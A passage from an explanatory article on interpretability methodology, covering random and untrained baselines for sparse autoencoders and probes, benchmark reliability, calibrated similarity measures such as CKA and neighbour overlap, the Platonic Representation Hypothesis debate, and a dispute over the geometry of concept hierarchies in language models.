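No restricted SAE matches the normal one on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on single-feature probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Taking the strongest baseline for each measure is a fair test of whether that measure can certify an SAE, but it doesn't support the broader claim that an SAE with random parts is as good as a normal one.

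Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests also count against "matching". Across three layers in two language models, normal SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better at sparse probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

The restricted SAEs also learn more than the word "random" suggests. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, which controls when features are active, and interpretability and sparse probing depend only on that. The relevant baseline for these two measures is therefore the frozen encoder, which did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its advantage over guessing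 was still about 60% of the normal SAE's, even though its activation patterns were random.

The soft-frozen decoder has a good deal of freedom as well. If $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $f$ is any direction perpendicular to it, then

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$, so the rule allows it, and 0.6 with $f$. The vectors here have 2,304 numbers, so even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with $f$. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of already being within 0.8 of a given feature, but a useful feature doesn't need to be that close. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence for their view.

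Their experiment on synthetic data avoids these problems because the true features are known. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and level of activity. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

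When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type recovered only three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with mostly the wrong features. This matters for groupings because a type of advice-seeker would probably be a rarer feature in ordinary text.

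The synthetic features were independent, unlike real ones. TopK's success also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions were again competitive with the normal one.

### Unreliable scores and partly trained SAEs

A small gap between a normal and a restricted SAE may also reflect noise in the score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran each test in the standard set five times on the same SAE, at the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used. For sparse probing with one feature, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The headline gap of 0.69 against 0.72 is smaller. For automated interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so 0.87 against 0.90 is probably a real difference, although the two studies used different SAEs.

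Chanin also saved SAEs at many points during training and scored each one, in effect using partly trained checkpoints as a baseline. Two of the tests measure the effect of switching off the features most associated with a concept. When Chanin switched off 500 features, both scores got worse with training, so barely trained SAEs ranked above fully trained ones. A measure that fails this check can't support a claim about what an SAE has learned. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests, and found a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets to be the most reliable alternative.

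Training length also affects comparisons with random SAEs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how similar an SAE's feature directions are across training runs with different random seeds. With limited training, the similarity can be within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries, even when the SAE's reconstruction of activations seems to have stopped improving. Longer training increased the similarity. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that their SAEs made most of their gains while the directions were still close to their random starting values. The success of their restricted SAEs may therefore depend partly on how long they trained the normal ones.

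### Reading a failure to beat the baseline

The main objection to untrained baselines is that they seem to lead to implausible conclusions. For example, if sentiment probes do no better on BERT than on randomly initialized copies of it, the natural conclusion is that BERT doesn't represent sentiment, which is hard to believe.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Probes predicted sentiment from every layer of both the trained and the random networks, so the information is present in both. The experiment found no evidence that training made it easier to decode. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise concludes that layers that don't beat the random baseline still contain information about grammatical categories, much of which comes from the token embeddings and survives the random layers. The trained model's gain over the random one reflects the effect of training.

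Two probes can also get the same score in different ways. A probe on a fully random network has to learn each word separately, so it can't use a word that was absent from its training data. A trained model's vectors for "dreadful" and "awful" are similar, so a probe that has learned one can often use the other. Researchers can reveal this difference by leaving some words, or whole templates, out of the probe's training set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests another approach, which is to choose a property that a linear probe can't read directly from the tokens. Marks's XOR is a good example.

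The opposite mistake is to treat a higher score than random networks as proof that the model encodes the proposed grouping. Training teaches a model that "mortgage" and "rent" belong together, so a trained model will usually beat a random one on any grouping that follows topic. The controls for topic and wording are therefore still needed.

Suppose that a researcher collects these accuracies for the four types of advice-seeker, on 200 held-out prompts:

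| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Fully random network | 48% |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | 51% |
| Trained embeddings alone | 55% |
| Trained model | 60% |

Nearly two-thirds of the trained model's advantage over guessing requires no training. Trained word vectors add another 7 points, and the trained layers add the last 5, raising accuracy from 55% to 60%. Comparing the trained model with the random blocks would overstate the layers' contribution as 9 points, because random blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the researcher would need more prompts before claiming that the layers contribute anything.

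## Comparing similarity scores with those of unrelated representations

Similarity methods compare how two systems arrange the same inputs, meaning which prompts lie close together and which lie far apart. Researchers use them to compare two models, a model and a brain, or a model and a proposed grouping. The maximum score is usually 1, but unrelated representations don't always score 0, and on one common measure they can score 0.80.

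### Three measures

Suppose two systems each compute a vector for each of the same $n$ inputs, $x_i$ in one system and $y_i$ in the other. The two systems' vectors may differ in dimension, and their entries may not correspond, so the measures compare only the relations between inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances. Let $D^X_{ij}$ be the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $D^Y_{ij}$ the distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with each pair of inputs counted once:

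$$\text{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

It equals 1 when both systems put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest.

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) uses dot products. The researcher subtracts each system's average vector from all its vectors and computes $K^X_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ and $K^Y_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^X_{ij}K^Y_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^X_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^Y_{ij})^2}}.$$

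Unlike RSA, these sums include each input paired with itself.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. If $N^X_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first system, and $N^Y_k(i)$ the same for the second, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}.$$

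### Testing a grouping with RSA

To test a proposed grouping, the researcher replaces one system's distances with a matrix $G$, where $G_{ij}$ is 0 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 1 if they aren't. The RSA score is the correlation between $G$ and the model's distances. A positive score means that inputs from different groups tend to be farther apart than inputs from the same group.

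The eight prompts from the earlier example form 28 pairs, 12 within a group and 16 across groups. Refusal rates differ by 0.12 on average within groups and 0.19 across groups, and the rank correlation between these differences and $G$ is 0.34. The correlation can't reach 1 because $G$ contains only zeros and ones, while the differences are graded. The highest correlation that any division of these prompts into two equal groups can reach is 0.63.

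If the researcher treats the 28 pairs as independent observations, the correlation has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. The pairs aren't independent, because each of the eight prompts appears in seven of them. The prompt with a refusal rate of 0.10 is far from nearly all the others, so it produces several large distances by itself. With 200 prompts there would be 19,900 pairs, but still only 200 exchangeable units.

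The researcher should therefore shuffle the labels among the prompts and rebuild $G$ each time, which moves whole rows and columns together. Shuffling the individual cells of $G$ would be wrong because it could put the first and second prompts in the same group, and the second and third in the same group, but the first and third in different groups. For the eight prompts, shuffling the labels gives p = 0.057, the same as the test on the difference in means.

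When there are few inputs, a researcher can also score every rival grouping, as in the earlier example with 35 ways to halve eight combinations of features. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with measures other than RSA. Their models played a game in which the correct responses reversed without warning, and the eight conditions were the combinations of hidden rule, response and outcome. Their plots show all 35 divisions and mark the four that matter for the task.

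### How different systems can get the same score

A high RSA score between two systems doesn't show that they respond to the same features of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, with networks they had built to work differently.

They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single pixel changed in each. The pixel's position indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and performing close to chance without it.

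Dujmović and colleagues placed two categories' pixels close together if the normal network represented those categories as similar. On test images that included the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was then about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions didn't follow the normal network's distances.

The same method worked with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that used only a small patch matched the brain data as well as a network trained on natural images. In a comparison with human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues based the positions on the hierarchy of the categories, without using the brain data. They put pixels for animate things near each other and pixels for faces even closer together, and the score again matched that of a normal network.

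That result is the most worrying for other research, because colour, texture and shape probably follow such hierarchies too. But Dujmović and colleagues deliberately added their confounds, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't show that confounds explain any published result.

A similarity score from one set of inputs may not hold for another. The normal and pixel-reading networks matched on images with the pixel but not on images without it. This limit applies even if, as some philosophers would argue, a system's representation is its pattern of similarities, so that two systems with the same pattern represent the world alike by definition.

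RSA can also miss a real similarity in what systems do. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed simple linear networks, in which many internal arrangements can compute the same function. RSA reliably tracked the function only when extra constraints left a single possible pattern of similarities. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two known features of their input. Scores between networks depended heavily on how difficult the features were, as well as on whether the networks had learned the same ones.

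Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing a system with a matrix built from a clear hypothesis, such as the matrix $G$ for a proposed grouping. The researcher knows what $G$ contains, so only the model's side of the comparison is unclear. The model's distances could still match $G$ because of topic, so the researcher should also test a rival matrix built from topics.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

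Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction for similarity that is already present in the inputs. They compute a matrix $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of two images, use linear regression to predict each system's similarities from it, and keep only what is left over:

$$\tilde K^X_{ij} = K^X_{ij} - \hat\alpha\,K^0_{ij}.$$

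They then compute RSA or CKA as usual from the remainders.

Their demonstration used ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two networks effectively random by adding large amounts of noise to every weight, and compared the networks' first layers on 20 images. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy with further training on similar images. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

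In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 trained networks with a network trained on different images, and counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA identified all of them. In the last four blocks, no measure identified more than 4%. The correction therefore seems to help mainly in earlier layers. (The trained networks had learned different categories, so their later layers may really have been different.)

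For a grouping of prompts, $K^0$ could hold the similarities between the prompts' averaged static word vectors. The researcher would subtract its contribution from both the model's matrix and $G$, then test whether what remains of $G$ still predicts what remains of the model's matrix. This removes only the features that $K^0$ measures, and Dujmović and colleagues warn that in rich data the important confounds may be unknown.

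The regression also treats pairs as independent. Cui and colleagues point out that pairs sharing an input might have correlated errors, but they found no problem when they ran a standard test for correlation between successive errors. This is reassuring for the correction, but it doesn't justify computing p-values from pairs, because each input appears in $n-1$ pairs and even a slight correlation adds up.

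### The width effect

Another problem with CKA, independent of the inputs, is that its score for unrelated representations rises with their width, the number of values in each vector.

Suppose two unrelated representations each assign every input a vector of $d$ values, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Within either representation, the dot product of an input's vector with itself is a sum of $d$ squares, each averaging 1, so it is about $d$. The dot product of two different inputs' vectors is zero on average, and its square is $d$ on average.

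The squared entries of $K^X$ therefore add up to about $nd^2$ from the $n$ inputs paired with themselves, plus $n^2d$ from the roughly $n^2$ pairs of different inputs. The same is true of $K^Y$. In the numerator of CKA, inputs paired with themselves contribute $nd^2$ again, because those entries are large and positive in both systems. The other products are as often negative as positive and cancel out. This gives

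$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Calculating the averages exactly, with the mean vector subtracted, gives $(n-1)d^2$ for the numerator and $(n-1)d(n+d)$ for each sum of squares in the denominator, so the ratio is the same. In wide representations, each input is much more similar to itself than to any other input, which raises the CKA between any two such representations, even unrelated ones.

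Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two systems are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one system has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width.

| Inputs | CKA, $d$ = 768 | CKA, $d$ = 4,096 | Overlap, $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
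| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

On the 200 advice-seeking prompts, two models with 4,096 values per vector could score 0.95 even if their representations were unrelated. The baseline for real activations will usually be lower than in the table because they vary much more in some directions than in others, which has the same effect as a smaller $d$. But it can still be high. It also tends to rise with model size because larger models are usually wider, so higher similarity scores between larger models may only reflect their width.

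Gröger and colleagues confirmed this pattern on real image models. They held the number of images at 1,024 and compared models of different widths from the same families. The score a pair needed to beat chance rose with the pair's total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

One remedy is to leave out each input's comparison with itself, as an "unbiased" version of CKA does. RSA always leaves out these comparisons, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA scores for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

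### Calibrated similarity

Gröger and colleagues propose a more general remedy that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the two systems.
2. Keep the first system's vectors in place and shuffle the second system's vectors among the inputs, so that the vector for a prompt about grief might be paired with one about mortgages. Recompute the score.
3. Repeat at least 200 times, and let $\tau$ be the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the original.
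4. If the maximum score is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The max-statistic procedure also applies when a study searches over pairs of layers, and the threshold is then computed from the score of the best pair in each shuffle.

The same Gaussian example shows why this rescaling makes sense. Suppose that two representations really do share something, and that their CKA would be $c$ with an unlimited number of inputs. With $n$ inputs, the pairs of different inputs no longer cancel out completely, and the expected score is about

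$$\frac{d+cn}{d+n}.$$

For $c$ = 0.25, $d$ = 4,096 and $n$ = 1,024, that is 0.85. Unrelated representations would score 0.80, so the true similarity of 0.25 shows up as a difference of only 0.05. Dividing this by the remaining range, 1 − 0.80, gives back 0.25. (The threshold $\tau$ is slightly above the average for unrelated data, so the calibrated score would be slightly lower.)

Calibration doesn't solve the problem that Cui and colleagues identified. Shuffling breaks every link between the two systems, including the link that exists only because both received the same inputs. Two untrained networks that place similar photographs close together will therefore score higher than the shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random Gaussian vectors, which contain no clusters for the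 networks to preserve.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim to which this correction has been applied is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn only from text and others only from images.

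Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The researchers processed the images with a vision model and the captions with a language model, then measured how much each item's neighbours overlapped between the two models. The overlap with vision models was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each pair, they took the most similar combination of layers. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

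| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k$ = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k$ = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto another. Like CKA, it depends on the arrangement of all the inputs. Its trend also weakened, whereas the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed.

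After calibration, all 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models do share some overall structure. The correlations, which aren't similarity scores, became weaker evidence that the models share more of this structure as they become more capable.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears. The result for unbiased CKA fits this conclusion better than the result for linear CKA, which still shows a moderate correlation of 0.45 after calibration. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so the drop in its correlation probably comes mostly from correcting for the search over layers. The two measures are so similar that the size of their disagreement after calibration is odd. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models from three families, so these correlations are less precise than the number of pairs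 suggests.

Gröger and colleagues use the neighbour results to propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on which inputs are near which. They say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse, because two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours. Their description seems fair, since Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbour overlap. The re-analysis leaves that main measurement intact but removes much of the support for the broader interpretation.

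### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, as well as on which inputs are neighbours. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar, and it showed almost no agreement after calibration. But the uncalibrated scores were near 1, which suggests that the measure treated each input as similar only to itself. If so, it captured little about neighbours' distances, and its low calibrated scores are weak evidence that models disagree about them.

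*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a better test. The paper argues that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances.

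The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also generally rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence in structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

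However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. An input's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, because otherwise replacing a longer link with it would shorten the tree. Each link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, so more than half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. A correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap is therefore not very surprising, and it is hard to tell how much the longer links between clusters contribute.

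Their results on distances are more convincing. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links, but gave each shared one a weight that depends on how well the two systems agree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D^X_{ij} - \log \tilde D^Y_{ij}|}{t}\right),$$

where $\tilde D$ is a distance after rescaling and a smaller $t$ is stricter. If the systems disagree about a distance by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t$ = 1, 0.39 at $t$ = 0.1 and practically zero at $t$ = 0.01. Neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original level at these settings, and spanning-tree overlap fell almost identically.

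A stricter rule has to lower the score, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so the lower scores alone prove little. More importantly, the trend with capability also weakened as the rule became stricter, for both measures. They found the same pattern with video and text, and with a different definition of distance. More capable models thus seem to be more alike in which inputs they group together, but to converge much less in how far apart they place inputs.

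### Neighbours in a larger set

The neighbour result also has a weakness, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) exposed by adding more data. With 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the set, and two models can easily produce the same ones because the set contains few close alternatives. If it contains only two pictures of cars, each will be among the other's neighbours in both models.

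Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their nearest neighbours in much larger sets. With $k$ = 10, the overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the set grew to 15 million items. The overlap stayed stable for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, so enlarging the set doesn't always lower it. In a dense set, the nearest neighbour of a car image might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

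The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when $k$ grew with the set, so that neighbours always made up 1% of it. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration already measured coarse structure, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items cover a large area. They also found that the trend with capability levels off for language models more recent than the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families that Gröger and colleagues used.

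*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. When $k$ is fixed, the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input are closer to it in a larger set, so the measure requires finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own measure, so the disagreement is mostly about how fine the agreement must be to count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes describing two models by the whole set of criteria on which they agree, which at least avoids having to choose one.

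### How much of the similarity a grouping explains

A proposed grouping would produce agreement on broad categories. Suppose two models process the 200 advice-seeking prompts, and both place each prompt's ten nearest neighbours among the 50 prompts of the same type, but their arrangements within each type are unrelated. Their expected overlap is 10/49, or 0.20, four times the baseline of 0.05 for unrelated models. A comparison with ordinary shuffles would correctly show that the models are similar, but not that the four types account for all of the similarity.

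To test whether two models share more than a grouping of prompts by type, the researcher can shuffle the second model's vectors only among prompts of the same type. This preserves the similarity due to the grouping but removes any finer correspondence between the models. Suppose the shuffled overlap is about 0.20. If the real overlap is also 0.20, the models share nothing beyond the grouping or something that coincides with it. If the real overlap is 0.35, they also agree on distinctions within the types.

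The researcher should then repeat the shuffle within topics, using topic groups of the same sizes as the type groups. If the overlap is 0.30 after shuffling within topics but only 0.20 after shuffling within types, topic is a better description of what the two models share than the four types of advice-seeker are.

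## A dispute over the geometry of concept hierarchies

Every mammal is an animal, and every animal is an organism. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claimed that language models represent such hierarchies with right angles. The paper won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on interpretability, and ICLR, a major machine learning conference, selected it for a talk in 2025, as it did 1.8% of submissions. Critics got similar pictures from meaningless categories, and Park and colleagues responded with new baselines.

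### What the theory predicts

A language model chooses the next token by comparing its final vector for the text so far, $\lambda(x)$, with a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Gemma-2B, the model in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens, and each output vector has 2,048 numbers. The dispute concerns only these output vectors, and Park and colleagues explicitly exclude the model's internal layers.

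They first whiten the output vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. A matching change to $\lambda(x)$ keeps all the model's predictions the same.

Park and colleagues used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which its word vectors have a high average projection and little spread, and set the length of the concept vector $\ell$ to that average. The result is similar to the plain average of the concept's word vectors, which is easier to calculate with.

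Two vectors are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that their dot product and their cosine are zero. The main prediction is

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The reasoning is that pushing $\lambda(x)$ along $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The step from "animal" to "mammal" should therefore have no component along $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it, so the two vectors are not themselves orthogonal.

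The second prediction concerns categories such as {mammal, bird, fish}. Park and colleagues represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid, with one concept vector at each corner.

### Toasters, penguins and jelly

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code with the same settings on three other inputs:

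- words for emotions, sorted under headings such as joy and sadness
- five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine"
- the original animal words, but with random vectors in place of Gemma's trained ones

All three gave similar pictures. The nonsense categories and the animal categories with random vectors both formed polytopes. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

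Their explanation starts with whitening, which pushes word vectors apart. Suppose word vectors have two numbers each, with an average of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides each number by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

The other part of the explanation is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, including the token vectors of an untrained network. The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ small products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

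Whitened word vectors are nearly orthogonal on average, as random vectors are, whatever the words mean. In any whitened set of $d$-dimensional vectors, the squared length of a vector averages $d$, and the squared dot product of two vectors also averages $d$, so a typical dot product is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a typical squared length. But this average covers billions of pairs of mostly unrelated words, so the vectors for mammals could still resemble one another.

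### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes the six vectors exactly orthogonal, each with length 1. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and the others are "rubes". Bleggs come in three kinds, and a is the only "lant". If each concept vector is the average of its word vectors, then

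$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a,$$

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{3}{9} = 0.$$

The made-up hierarchy satisfies the prediction perfectly. (The published version adds the three vectors without dividing by three, which would give −2. Also, subtracting the average vector leaves cosines of −0.2 between the six tokens instead of exact right angles, but the final answer is still zero.)

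The example is sound, but near-orthogonality isn't enough to explain it. If the vectors for two unrelated concepts, $P$ for the parent and $C$ for the child, are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between $P$ and $C-P$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71, which is far from zero. The invented hierarchy passes because "lant" and "blegg" share a token.

Near-orthogonality does explain another of Park and colleagues' predictions, that $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". Three unrelated vectors would almost always pass that test.

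The shared words also affect the original picture, which plots words against the vectors for "animal" and "mammal". A reader of the critique pointed out that the words for mammals belong to the set that defines "animal", so they have to score high on both vectors. The reader asked why anyone would expect the nonsense version to look different, and the same question applies to the original.

### Park's reply

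Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but disputed the result for emotions. Golechha and colleagues had presented a plot as evidence that "sadness" is orthogonal to the step between "sadness" and "joy", without computing a vector for "joy". Park computed one from their word lists and got a cosine of 0.68.

The cosine between "sadness" and "joy" themselves was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. A positive cosine is reasonable, though Golechha and colleagues had expected a negative one for opposites. A sentence about someone listening to an old song, for example, makes both "joy" and "sadness" more likely than "mortgage". A positive cosine also fits the theory, in which both vectors contain the vector for "emotion".

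The revised paper adds two kinds of baseline. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The other shuffles the output vectors among all the tokens, so that the vector for "dog" might now belong to "sandwich". The table shows the cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child.

| Word vectors | Parent | Words used for each concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
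| Real | Real | All | About 0 |
| Real | Random concept | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | All | About 0 |
| Real | Real | Separate 70% samples | About 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues take the result for random parents as evidence that the orthogonality isn't just a by-product of high dimensions. That conclusion is correct, but it follows from the algebra for unrelated vectors, which gives −0.71 without any data from a language model. A random parent removes both the shared meaning and the shared words, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

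Shuffling the word vectors removes the meaning but keeps the shared words, and the orthogonality remains. Park and colleagues explain why with a child concept made up of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose that all six word vectors are orthogonal and have squared length $L$. Each of the three shared words contributes $L/(3\times 6)$ to the dot product of the two averages:

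$$C\cdot P = 3\times\frac{L}{18} = \frac{L}{6}, \qquad P\cdot P = 6\times\frac{L}{36} = \frac{L}{6}.$$

The difference, $(C-P)\cdot P$, is zero. It is also zero for any set of words inside any larger set, so the first version of the experiment could not have failed.

To break this link, Park and colleagues computed each concept vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so the child's sample contained some words that the parent's lacked. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, unlike the shuffled ones. Results for Llama-3-8B were largely the same.

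### What the split adds

The −0.2 for shuffled vectors follows from the sampling. On a scale where the parent's sampled words average 1 along the parent vector, words outside that sample average 0 when the vectors are shuffled. Each child word has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample, so the child's words average 0.7, and the step from parent to child points slightly against the parent vector. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

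This does not apply to real word vectors, because words outside the sample also score close to 1. In another experiment, Park and colleagues fitted each concept vector to 70% of the concept's words and measured the remaining 30%. With real vectors, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored near 0.

The surviving orthogonality therefore follows largely from the held-out result. That result is solid. Words in a WordNet category share a component, and a vector fitted to some of the words also detects it in the rest. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the training words, which a probe can achieve even for a meaningless set.

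This orthogonality isn't specific to hierarchies. Suppose a researcher takes a random half of the words for animals and calls it a child concept. Its members are animals, so they should also score close to 1 along $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, with the same average as animals in general. The vector from the parent to this meaningless child would then be nearly orthogonal to the parent, even with separate samples. Park and colleagues didn't run this baseline, which is the most important one for testing their claim.

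A null baseline has to keep every feature of the procedure except the one the claim is about. Here the claim is that a real subcategory, such as mammals, has a special geometric relation to its parent. Random parents and shuffled vectors both change too much, because random parents also remove the words that parent and child share, and shuffling also stops "animal" from being a coherent category. Using a random subset of the animal words as the child removes only the child's meaning and keeps the real vectors, the real parent, the overlap and the sampling.

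The orthogonality test could still have failed on real subcategories, and a failure would have been informative. If mammals were much more typical animals than insects are, the words for mammals might have scored well above 1 along $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and the cosine would have been positive. Cosines near zero suggest that the members of a subcategory are, on average, about as "animal" as other animals. But Park and colleagues chose each parent vector partly to minimise the spread of its words, which makes near-zero cosines more likely.

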